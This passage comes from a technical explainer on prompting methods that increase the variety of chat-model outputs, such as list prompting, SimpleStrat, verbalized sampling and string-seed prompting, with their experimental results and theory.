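| GPT-4.1 | Poems | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
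| GPT-4.1 | Stories | 19.0 | 27.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Jokes | 27.0 | 58.0 | 56.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | Poems | 13.2 | 26.8 | 14.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Stories | 25.6 | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | Jokes | 49.2 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Poems | 12.4 | 24.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stories | 22.8 | 28.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Jokes | 19.8 | 53.0 | 55.8 |

Jokes gained the most, while poems gained a great deal with some models and nothing with GPT-4.1. Multi-turn prompting worked as well as asking for a list on jokes but helped little with poems.

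Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Lists raised the average rating from 1.83 to 2.93 for jokes, but only from 1.90 to 2.07 for poems and from 2.74 to 2.76 for stories. The stories came from DeepSeek-R1, whose automatic score on the story task had risen from 24.8 to 41.8. Each average rests on only 30 pairs, but the wide gap between the automatic and human results suggests that the automatic score reflects differences that readers don't count as a different plot.

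### Dividing the answers before sampling

Stratified prompting avoids lists of answers altogether. It divides the possible answers into groups, picks a group at random, and asks for one answer from that group. Pollsters do something similar when they sample each part of a population separately. SimpleStrat, the method that Wong and colleagues propose, has the model work out the groups itself:

1. The model proposes true-or-false properties that split the valid answers roughly in half, as a good opening question in the game of twenty questions would. For US states, one property is lying east of the Mississippi.
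2. The model estimates the fraction of valid answers that have each property, after listing reasons for a higher and a lower figure. It then drops redundant properties and keeps at most three.
3. Ordinary code draws true or false for each property with those probabilities and adds the result to the request, which might become a request for a state east of the Mississippi and south of the Missouri Compromise line.

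If ρ(g) is the probability of drawing group g, answer a has the final probability

q(a) = Σ ρ(g) × p( a | request for an answer from g )

The 1/k ceiling doesn't apply here because the model writes one answer per call, but if the model follows the instruction, an answer that belongs to only one group still can't come up more often than that group does. With four equally likely regions, for example, a state that lies in a single region can come up at most 25% of the time. Collapse can also continue inside each group. Three properties make at most eight groups, so a model that always gave the same answer for a group would produce at most eight different answers.

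Drawing the properties separately treats them as independent, so some combinations may fit no answer. Wong and colleagues let the model reply "Invalid" in that case, and the code draws again.

The SimpleStrat paper tested its method on CoverageQA, a new set of 105 questions with an average of 28.7 valid answers each. Ten of the questions were handwritten, and the rest were generated from Wikidata. The test measured the share of valid answers that appeared at least once in 100 GPT-4o calls per question. Compared with direct prompting, SimpleStrat raised this share by about 0.2 on the handwritten questions and by at most 0.05 on the generated ones. When the question was to name one of the Great Lakes, direct prompting at a temperature of 1.5 produced Huron once in 100 calls and never produced Ontario, while SimpleStrat produced all five lakes.

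Wong and colleagues computed exact answer probabilities for four Llama 3 and 3.1 chat models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The average KL divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 2.80 to 1.66 on the handwritten questions and from 2.85 to 2.49 on the generated ones. The smaller improvement is more representative because generated questions make up nine tenths of the set.

The method aims for equal shares throughout and does not use the base model's frequencies. A user who knew how often the base model's answers fall in each group could replace ρ with those frequencies. That would correct the group totals, but the chat model would still determine the frequencies within each group.

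Because code picks the group, the answers vary even at temperature zero. According to slides for a later talk on *SimpleStrat*, the method gives up to five times the coverage on CoverageQA, and creative writing is about as varied at temperature zero as at 1. But the method depends on the model finding useful properties. Wong and colleagues warn that the model's choices and estimates may reflect biases about race and gender, and recommend inspecting those choices and estimates before any critical use.

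### Choosing the length of the list

A longer list covers more answers per call, but it also lowers the ceiling and tends to contain worse answers. Zhang and colleagues noticed the drop in quality and used lists of 5 for creative writing and competition mathematics, and lists of 20 for questions with short factual answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured the trade-off on 18 open chat models. They asked for one answer, two answers or every answer the model could give, and repeated the call until they had 50 answers to each question. The figures below are for requests taken from real chat logs, with a model picked at random for each question. A reward model scored quality from 1 to 10.

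| Answers requested per call | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Answers were also shorter when the prompt asked for all of them instead of one. On a second set of questions, the average length fell by about two thirds.

Liu and colleagues found that quality fell and became more erratic as each list went on, so a uniform draw gives a weak last item the same chance as a strong first one. Always taking the first item would avoid this but bring back the collapse, because the first item has no earlier ones to differ from. A model may also tend to put common answers first, in which case a uniform draw discards some information about frequency.

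Repetition between calls limits how many new answers additional lists can add. The instruction to give different answers applies only within a list, and each new call starts without any record of earlier lists. Llama 3.3 70B wrote an average of 12.5 answers per list, so 50 answers took about four lists, but only 16.4 of the 50 were distinct. If the first list contained no repeats, the other three added about four new answers in total. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion parameters, wrote lists half as long and produced 42.6 distinct answers, though of lower quality (3.0 against 4.2). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both newer commercial models, fell in between with 24.2 and 27.0 distinct answers.

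On 23 simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, repeated lists from GPT-4o covered 90% of the valid answers after 50 items and 94% after 1,000. The prompt's wording mattered more than the extra 950 items. When Liu and colleagues put the request for all answers in a general system prompt, which sets the model's instructions before the user's question, coverage after 50 items was 68%.

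Keeping earlier answers in the prompt prevents repeats between calls, but it makes each prompt longer and further lowers the maximum share any one answer can have. After 50 turns without a repeat, each answer makes up exactly 2% of the total, even one that the base model would have given most of the time.

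## Asking for answers with probabilities

A uniform draw from a list gives every item the same chance, even if the base model would produce some far more often than others. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2025, is meant to preserve those differences. The user asks the model for several answers in one call, with a probability for each, and can then draw common answers more often than rare ones.

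The published prompt is a short system message that asks for five possible responses to each query, each with a text and a numeric probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. The version used in the experiments asks for the same two fields in JSON and defines the probability as an estimate "relative to the full distribution". Both versions put each response's text before its probability, so the probability can't affect that response, though it can affect later ones.

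### From a prompt to one joke

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, five direct requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one, about a car that got a flat tire by running over a fork in the road. Verbalized sampling produced the five jokes below. The paper prints the jokes without their probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

| Joke | Written probability | After rescaling | Range for the draw |
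|---|---|---|---|
| A car applies for a job to drive its career forward | 0.28 | 0.350 | 0 to 0.350 |
| A Jedi drives a Toy-Yoda | 0.22 | 0.275 | 0.350 to 0.625 |
| A sheep drives a Lamb-orghini | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.625 to 0.8125 |
| A car leaves a bicycle that was two-tired to commit | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.8125 to 0.9375 |
| A car goes to a museum for the drive-by paintings | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 to 1 |

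Getting from this reply to a single joke takes three steps:

1. The software splits the reply into five pairs of text and number.
2. It adds up the numbers, which come to 0.80, and divides each by that total.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the joke whose range contains it. A draw of 0.71 returns the sheep joke.

The probabilities of the five listed jokes add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to the jokes the model left out. Dividing each probability by 0.80 spreads that 0.20 across the five jokes.

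### Weighted and uniform draws

The theory behind verbalized sampling assumes that an answer is drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities the model writes, but most of the experiments skipped this step. For poems, stories, jokes and factual questions, Zhang and colleagues kept every answer from each call and counted them all equally. Any advantage over asking for a plain list in these experiments must therefore come from the change in the prompt.

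The right way to draw an answer from the list depends on how the model compiled it. If the model listed the main answers, only the probabilities show how frequent each one is, so the draw should be weighted by them. But if the model sampled the items at random, as the prompt asks, common answers already appear on more lists, and a weighted draw favours them a second time.

For example, suppose answers A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model lists two independent draws, with repeats allowed. A uniform pick from the list returns A 50% of the time, while a pick weighted by perfectly accurate probabilities returns it 58% of the time. The prompt asks for both a random sample and probabilities, and a user can't tell from one reply which kind of list the model has written.

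### Reasoning, further turns and a limit on probability

Zhang and colleagues tested two extensions. In the chain-of-thought variant, the model writes out reasoning before it gives the list. In the multi-turn variant, the user asks for further batches in the same conversation. The user also asks for a "confidence" between 0 and 1, defined as how typical the response is, because that wording had worked best.

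They compared seven ways of defining the number, including a percentage, a relative likelihood and perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. All seven produced more varied poems than the baselines did, and none had a significant overall advantage. The gain in variety therefore seems to depend little on how the number is defined.

The prompt can also require every response to have a probability below some limit, such as 0.10. In tests on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits generally produced more varied poems, stories and jokes. The model probably treats the limit as a request for something less typical, because a literal limit would exclude almost no poems. A 100-token poem whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, far below even a limit of 0.001.

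A probability limit is easier to interpret on factual questions with a fixed set of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage of the valid answers improved as the limit fell to about 0.1. GPT-4.1's coverage dropped slightly at 0.01, and below that the models often returned nothing. This is expected, because if a question has 20 equally likely answers, each has a probability of 0.05, which is above a limit of 0.01. The proportion of correct answers declined gradually as the limit fell below 0.9.

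A limit is therefore useful for finding rare answers, but it makes the base model's distribution harder to match. If the base model would give one answer half the time, a chat model following a limit of 0.10 would leave that answer out.

### What the three claims establish

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with the completely collapsed chat model from their analysis of lists. For any given prompt, it always returns the completion that the base model finds most likely. They make three claims about this model:

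- Asked for a single answer, it always returns the base model's most likely answer.
- Asked for a list, it always returns the same list, so a random pick gives each item the same probability.
- Asked for answers with probabilities, it always returns the same answers and numbers, but a pick weighted by those numbers can reproduce the base distribution.

The first two claims follow from the assumption of complete collapse. For the third, suppose the fixed reply contains answers y₁ to yₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ. A weighted pick returns yᵢ with probability pᵢ. Now let k be the number of all possible answers, and set

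pᵢ = π_ref(yᵢ | x)

where x is the original request for one answer and π_ref is the base model. The weighted pick then has exactly the base model's distribution.

This proves that a list with probabilities can encode the base distribution, which a uniform pick from a fixed list of different items cannot. It doesn't prove that the model will write the right probabilities, because the proof sets them to the right values itself. The same argument would work for any other distribution. For example, setting every pᵢ to 1/k would show that verbalized sampling can produce equal shares.

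The idealized model would write the base model's most likely completion of the request for answers *with probabilities*. If that completion resembles a web page that ranks jokes by percentage, the percentages could be poll results or made up. The assumption doesn't require them to reflect how often the base model would tell each joke.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction needs a sufficiently accurate model, and they bound the error. If every written probability is within ε of the base probability, then so is every answer's final probability. However, small errors can add up across many answers. With 50 answers that are each off by 0.01, the total variation distance (TV) can reach 0.25.

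The proof also needs a list of every possible answer, whereas the experiments mostly asked for 5 or 20. Suppose the k listed answers together have a base probability of c, and the numbers beside them are in exactly the right proportions. After rescaling, each listed answer has probability p(a)/c and every other answer has probability zero. The distance from the base distribution is then

TV = 1 − c

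Accurate numbers help a great deal when a few answers hold most of the probability. In the earlier example, the five answers have base probabilities of 70%, 10%, 8%, 7% and 5%. If the list includes only the first three, c is 0.88 and a weighted draw has a TV of 0.12. A uniform draw from the same three answers has a TV of 0.49, because the 1/k ceiling limits the most common answer to a third.

Jokes are a much harder case. If the base model spread its probability evenly over 100 jokes, a fixed list of five would have a c of 0.05 and a TV of 0.95, even if the model's stated probabilities were perfect. Doing better requires lists that change from call to call, which the completely collapsed model in the proof can't produce. Real chat models vary their lists, but then the second claim no longer holds strictly either, because an item that appears on more lists is drawn more often even when sampling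 uniformly from each list.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether models write accurate probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' test on US states, the written probabilities came close to the frequencies of state names in web text. However, this was a favourable case because the test used a single question with 50 familiar answers.

### Poems, stories and jokes

The creative-writing experiments that compared lists with direct prompting also tested verbalized sampling, again with five texts per call and the same variety score. They used 100 prompts for each type of text, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

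| Prompt | Poems: variety | Poems: quality | Stories: variety | Stories: quality | Jokes: variety | Jokes: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.3 | 59.7 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| List of five | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 83.9 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| With chain of thought | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |
| Multi-turn | 23.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 81.7 |

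The standard version of verbalized sampling produced 1.6 times as much variety as direct prompting on stories, 1.9 times as much on poems and 2.1 times as much on jokes. Most of this gain came from asking for a list, as the plain list prompt achieved about 60% of the gain on stories, two thirds on poems and 85% on jokes.

The effect of asking for probabilities also differed between models. On poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 22.2 with the list prompt to 28.2 with the verbalized-sampling prompt, but o3's fell slightly, from 26.8 to 26.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed. Some of the difference may come from the prompts' format or wording, since the list prompt asks for a plain Python list, while the verbalized-sampling prompt asks for JSON and mentions a full distribution of responses.

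Asking for probabilities increased diversity more in human ratings than in the automatic score. The table adds the ratings for verbalized sampling to those already given for direct prompting and lists. A higher rating means the texts were less similar.

| Task and model | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
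| Jokes, Qwen3-235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list again accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities increased the ratings more than asking for a list did. This is the best evidence in Zhang and colleagues' paper that asking for probabilities has its own effect on creative writing. But the samples are small, each task used a single model, and the raters agreed only moderately about poems.

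The stories illustrate the higher ratings. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", direct prompting produced three stories about a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

Verbalized sampling lowered average quality slightly, by about one point on poems and jokes and three points on stories. Plain lists lowered it nearly as much on poems and stories, which suggests that the drop there comes mainly from writing several texts in one reply. Some models lost more than the average; Llama 3.1 70B's joke quality, for example, fell from 84.3 to 76.4 with verbalized sampling and to 78.1 with a plain list.

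Raising the temperature can add further variety. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that verbalized sampling balanced variety and quality better than direct or list prompting. But users can't always change the temperature. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) notes that the commercial models in its experiments don't allow it in thinking mode.

### Did larger models gain more?

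Zhang and colleagues report that larger models (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones (GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They attribute this to the difficulty of the prompt. The model has to write several answers, estimate a probability for each and keep to a strict format, which a weaker model may do less well.

The results for individual models support this only in part. The table shows how many points of variety each gained over direct prompting.

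| Task and prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, standard | 6.4 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 14.8 |
| Poems, chain of thought | 6.6 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Stories, standard | 10.4 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Jokes, standard | 36.6 | 33.2 | 37.6 | 36.8 |

The larger models' advantage is clearest for poems with chain of thought, where both gained more than twice as much in variety as their smaller counterparts. As GPT-4.1's poems became more varied, their quality fell from 68.6 to 60.5. With the standard prompt, the smaller model in each pair gained slightly more on stories and jokes.

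*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used multi-turn verbalized sampling to vary test instructions for computer-use agents, and also found larger gains in stronger models. However, its baseline didn't separate the effect of asking for probabilities from the effect of asking for a list.

### Simulated donors

Zhang and colleagues simulated a study of charitable giving so that they could compare the results with a human distribution. In the original study, one person tried to persuade another to donate part of a two-dollar payment to Save the Children. In the simulation, a model took on the persona of the person being persuaded, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and the software picked one to continue the conversation.

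They compared the donations with those in 200 real dialogues using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A KS of 0 means that the distributions are identical. The results below are averages over nine models.

| Method | KS statistic | Error per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| List | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized sampling, five replies, weighted draw | 0.246 | 0.628 |
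| Verbalized sampling, model chooses how many replies, uniform draw | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Small Llama model fine-tuned on real dialogues | 0.119 | 0.608 |

The overall distribution of donations became much more realistic, but the error for individual dialogues barely changed. In one simulated conversation, the donor offered ten cents and then withdrew the offer because money for groceries was tight that week. Such changes of mind make a simulated group more lifelike but don't help predict how much a particular person will give.

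The uniform draw did better than the weighted one here, which doesn't fit the theory well. A weighted draw favours replies that the model rates as typical, which may bring back some of the collapse. But the number of candidate replies also differed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Training data and dice

Variety is also useful in training data, because a model learns less from many versions of one problem than from many different problems. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with every prompting method. They then fine-tuned three smaller Qwen models on each set, using solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Training on the repetitive questions from direct prompting lowered average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 32.8% to 30.6%. Accuracy rose to 34.3% with questions from lists, 36.1%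 with verbalized sampling and 37.5% with the multi-turn variant.

The standard version beat lists by an average of 2.7 points with questions written by GPT-4.1, but by 0.8 points with Gemini's. Variety also doesn't guarantee sound questions. One example in the paper requires a line that runs from corner A of a triangle to a point D on the opposite side and bisects the angle at corner C, which is impossible.

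In a second data experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Direct prompting produced a wrong solution only 34% of the time, and those solutions were mostly alike. Verbalized sampling with chain of thought did so 89% of the time. Adding wrong solutions from standard verbalized sampling to 1,000 correct examples raised the accuracy of a model trained on them from 34.1% to 36.6%, while adding wrong solutions from plain lists lowered it to 33.4%.

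Rolling a die is a simpler test because the right distribution is known. Over 600 simulated rolls, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution was 0.926 for direct prompting, 0.058 for lists of five and 0.027 for verbalized sampling. A fair die would average about 0.004 over 600 rolls, so even verbalized sampling fell short of fair rolls. Chain of thought with one roll per call did worse than direct prompting, at 1.163.

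Asking for a list of random numbers doesn't help every model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tested prompts that requested 10 or 35 values per call, without probabilities. OLMo-3 7B matched the target distributions better at both lengths, but Llama 3.2 1B did worse in nearly every comparison. Longer lists weren't practical because models consistently skipped numbers or stopped early.

### Factual accuracy and refusals

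A prompt that encourages unusual answers could also encourage false ones. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked for five guesses for each of 300 short factual questions. With verbalized sampling, the guess with the highest written probability was correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for direct prompting. Adding chain of thought raised this to 34.8%, but chain of thought without a list reached 34.2%. Results varied more by model, and Qwen3-235B fell from 41.6% with direct prompting to 38.1% with standard verbalized sampling and 31.0% with a plain list.

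They also tested six models on 353 harmful requests. The average refusal rate was 98.2% with direct prompting, 97.5% with verbalized sampling and 97.2% with lists. The difference between direct prompting and verbalized sampling averages fewer than three requests per model. When asked for a quick way to start a forest fire, a model wrote several differently worded refusals.

The main drawback is the extra computation. If a user asks for five answers and keeps one, that answer takes roughly five times as much computation as direct prompting.

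### Do the numbers add anything to the list?

The main challenge to verbalized sampling comes from Liu and colleagues, who left it out of their main experiments because it did no better than a plain request for all possible answers, and sometimes did worse. They compared four prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, putting the request for all answers in either the user's prompt or a system prompt, with and without a request for probabilities. The system prompt that includes probabilities closely follows Zhang and colleagues' original wording.

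The table gives their results after 50 answers for the simple questions and 200 for the open-ended ones. For simple questions, the score is the percentage of valid answers found. For open-ended questions, it is the total quality of the distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total.

| Model and place of the request | Simple, list only | Simple, with probabilities | Open-ended, list only | Open-ended, with probabilities |
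|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, user's prompt | 88.6 | 89.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, system prompt | 72.0 | 79.2 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, user's prompt | 89.8 | 84.3 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 68.1 | 68.6 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

Asking for probabilities in the user prompt clearly hurt GPT-4o and had mixed effects on Llama. Asking for them in the system prompt helped a little in three comparisons and by seven points in the fourth. The location and wording of the request often mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. Comparing the original verbalized-sampling prompt with the best list prompt therefore mixes the effect of asking for probabilities with the effect of location and wording, and much of the verbalized-sampling prompt's disadvantage comes from the system prompt.

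The results also differ from Zhang and colleagues' because Liu and colleagues asked for every answer the model could think of, so asking for probabilities as well had less to add. Zhang and colleagues asked for 5 or 20 answers, so anything that changed which answers made the list could change the results. Even so, verbalized sampling helped only slightly on Zhang and colleagues' factual questions, with average coverage of 67%, compared with 64% for lists.

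Neither comparison of coverage drew answers in proportion to their stated probabilities, although unequal frequencies are the only thing those probabilities can add to a single fixed list. Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can produce many different answers without stating probabilities, but they don't show whether a weighted draw would match a base model better than a uniform one. An experiment could test this by drawing both ways from the same lists of answers with probabilities and comparing each result with base-model samples. A second experiment could replace the probabilities with an irrelevant number, such as a word count, to see whether the format alone increases variety.

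Some applications don't use the probabilities. *Lost in the Request* (2026) rewrites email requests in contrasting styles using a procedure it calls verbalized sampling. Each call returns six candidates with different framings from a menu, and code chooses the valid candidate whose opening words have appeared least often so far. The variety comes from generating six candidates together, the menu of framings and the selection rule.

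Other evidence suggests that the prompt doesn't recover all of the variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers of post-trained models to their pretrained weights, then tested the restored and unrestored models with the same verbalized-sampling prompt. In all three model families, the restored models gave more varied answers to open-ended questions, and precision stayed high.

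Direct comparisons on newer models are scarce. Zhang and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, and Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only with the plain request for all answers.

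## Random strings and seeds in the prompt

Seed-string prompting has the model make the random draw itself from a piece of random text, whereas verbalized sampling leaves the draw to ordinary software. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) proposed the version in which the model writes the text.

The system prompt tells the model to generate a random string with no obvious pattern, reason in a way that bases every random choice on the whole string, and then give one final answer. The model chooses which calculation to use. Each call returns a single answer, so the 1/k ceiling on lists doesn't apply and the calls can run in parallel.

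### A 70/30 choice, step by step

Suppose a user wants answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3.

1. The model writes a string, such as k7#Qz2.
2. It converts each character to its number in ASCII, a standard character code. Here the numbers are 107, 55, 35, 81, 122 and 50.
3. It adds them up to get 450 and takes the remainder after division by 10, which is 0.
4. Remainders from 0 to 6 stand for A and remainders from 7 to 9 stand for B, so the model answers A.

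If the string had ended in 9 instead of 2, the total would have been 457, the remainder 7 and the answer B.

The randomness still comes from the sampling software. When a chat model answers A or B directly, nearly all the probability may be on one token, so sampling rarely changes the answer. An arbitrary string has many plausible characters at each position, so sampling produces a different string on each call. At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt would return the same string and answer.

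Misaki and Akiba used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 1,200 replies from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For equal probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 mostly added up character codes, as above. For unequal ones, it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies the running total by a fixed number before adding each new code, so the order of the characters also matters. In one 30/70 coin flip, the calculation gave 29 on a scale from 0 to 99, and the model answered heads because 29 was below the cutoff of 30.

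### Why the sum is more even than the characters

Chat models don't write uniformly random characters, but a sum can be close to uniform even when its parts aren't. Suppose each character's code is odd 60% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is odd when exactly one of them is odd, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. With three characters, the sum is odd 50.4% of the time. Each added character flips the total between odd and even often enough to remove most of the remaining imbalance.

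Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this for sums. It assumes that the characters are independent and that the model does the arithmetic correctly. Let M be the number of possible remainders and tᵢ the total variation distance (TV) between character i's remainder and a uniform one. If M is a prime number no larger than the alphabet, the distance of the sum's remainder from uniform is at most

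½ √(M − 1) × (2t₁) × (2t₂) × … × (2tₙ)

If every tᵢ is below ½ by some fixed margin, each factor is below 1 and the bound shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer. In the odd-and-even example, M is 2 and each tᵢ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 for one character, 0.02 for two and 0.004 for three. These values equal the exact distances.

Ten isn't prime, so the 70/30 example needs the general form of the theorem, which also depends on the remainders modulo 2 and 5, because a pattern in those remainders can persist in the total however long the string is. For example, if the model wrote only characters with even codes, the total would always be even. The possible remainders modulo 10 would be 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, four of which stand for A, so A would come up about 80% of the time. Without such a pattern, convergence is fast. If each character's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 are all within 0.2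 of uniform, the bound is 1.5 × 0.4ⁿ, or about 0.015 after five characters and 0.0002 after ten.

A language model chooses each character in light of the previous ones, so independence is doubtful. The other theorem drops it. It assumes only that, whatever came before, every one of the L characters in the alphabet has a probability of at least δ. It also assumes that someone picks the hash function at random from a 2-universal family, meaning that any two different strings have at most a 1/M chance of getting the same result. Averaged over that choice, the distance from uniform is at most

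½ √M × c^(n/2), where c = (1 − (L − 1)δ)² + (L − 1)δ²

Any positive δ makes c less than 1, so this bound also shrinks with length. DeepSeek-R1's strings averaged 45 characters from an alphabet of 167, and after some characters the rarest successors had roughly a tenth of the probability they would have under a uniform distribution. These figures give a δ of about 0.0006 and a bound of about 0.015 for ten outcomes. However, the theorem assumes a randomly chosen hash function, and nothing in the prompt makes the model choose one at random, so the theorem describes a somewhat better procedure than the one the model follows.

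In full, both theorems include an error term for the finite number of calls, which falls with the square root of that number. Even a perfect random generator has this error. For unequal target probabilities, the proof divides a uniform range into blocks of matching sizes, as the example does by giving seven remainders to A and three to B.

The independence assumption is roughly right where it matters. In DeepSeek-R1's strings, neighbouring character codes taken modulo 2, 3 or 9 were within a total variation distance of 0.02 to 0.06 from independence.

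### Results on five models

Misaki and Akiba measured accuracy mainly with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R), where R = ½(P + Q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no answer in common. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when an answer never appears in one of the distributions.

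The tests covered a fair coin, a 30/70 coin, a uniform choice among rock, paper and scissors, a 10/20/70 version of that choice, and a nine-way choice with eight words at 8% and one at 36%. The direct prompt also asked the model to reason before answering, so the comparison isolates the effect of the string. The table gives the JS divergence in thousandths, first with direct prompting and then with a seed string, averaged over ten batches of 100 calls.

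| Model | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Even three-way | 10/20/70 | Nine-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 111.5 → 3.5 | 136.0 → 15.3 | 117.3 → 15.7 | 297.3 → 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 → 4.4 | 117.3 → 9.6 | 60.6 → 7.1 | 113.1 → 9.8 | 290.3 → 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.3 → 0.9 | 86.1 → 13.1 | 67.1 → 10.3 | 115.5 → 17.4 | 61.6 → 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 109.5 → 2.5 | 104.6 → 1.8 | 108.7 → 1.3 | 260.6 → 11.5 |
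| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 → 3.0 | 69.6 → 1.5 | 106.3 → 5.0 | 49.5 → 4.3 | 138.2 → 18.1 |
| Ordinary random generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The seed string reduced GPT-4o's divergence by 72–92%. Without it, GPT-4o's divergence on the 30/70 coin was 117.3, the value a model gets by answering tails in every call. With it, the total variation distance on that task fell from 0.30 to 0.11, but a visible bias remained, since a random generator scores 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write much longer reasoning, came close to the random generator.

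QwQ-32B did slightly worse on the fair coin, but the difference is well within the variation between batches. It had little to gain there, because its direct answers were already nearly as even as a random generator's. In a separate run of 1,000 replies, though, 947 strings began with the digit 7. In 50 replies the model used only the first character, ignoring most of the randomness available in the string. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with 7, and they produced 43 tails and 2 heads. This flaw would shift the overall split by about two percentage points.

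The method also fails when a model can't do the arithmetic. On the fair coin, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters worsened from 20.8 to 106.7. Small models with extra reasoning training improved on most tasks. Even DeepSeek-R1 did worse when its strings were too long. On the nine-way choice, its TV was 0.45 with 8 characters, 0.14 with about 24 and 0.26 with about 140. The theorems predict steady improvement with length, and Misaki and Akiba attribute the later decline to arithmetic errors.

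### Rock-paper-scissors and open-ended requests

In rock-paper-scissors, uniformly random play breaks even on average against any opponent. Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100 games against each of ten strong programs, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. Only the programs could see the full history of moves and look for patterns. With the seed string, the model's average score stayed near zero. It scored lower when told to vary its moves without a string, and it lost consistently when told only to play well.

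Stories and recommendations have no fixed set of options, so the model has to invent the options that the string selects from. In one reply to a request for a fable about a lemur and a light bulb, DeepSeek-R1 split its string into groups of characters and added up the character codes in each. The remainders after dividing these totals supposedly determined an urban alley for the setting, a philosophical lemur and a flickering bulb. The model printed only the chosen option beside each remainder, so a reader can't tell whether it used the number to select the alley or added the number afterwards. Misaki and Akiba warn that reasoning models may make up the derivation unless the prompt has them write out the steps.

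The effect on variety is still measurable. Misaki and Akiba collected eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of the open-ended requests in NoveltyBench. A classifier counted how many of the eight were really different. A second score, utility, rates the quality of the answers but gives no credit for repeats. The table shows averages over the 100 handwritten requests.

| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Utility |
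|---|---|---|
| Direct, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Direct, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Reworded requests | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random numbers from a software tool | 5.72 | 5.33 |
| Random string supplied in the prompt | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Random string written by the model | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The model's own string produced the most variety, but a temperature of 1.0 gave slightly higher utility and needs no extra text. On 1,000 requests from real chat logs, the seed string raised the number of different answers from 3.39 to 5.25 and utility from 4.08 to 4.86. Misaki and Akiba didn't test higher temperatures on that larger set.

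### Why another sampling algorithm failed

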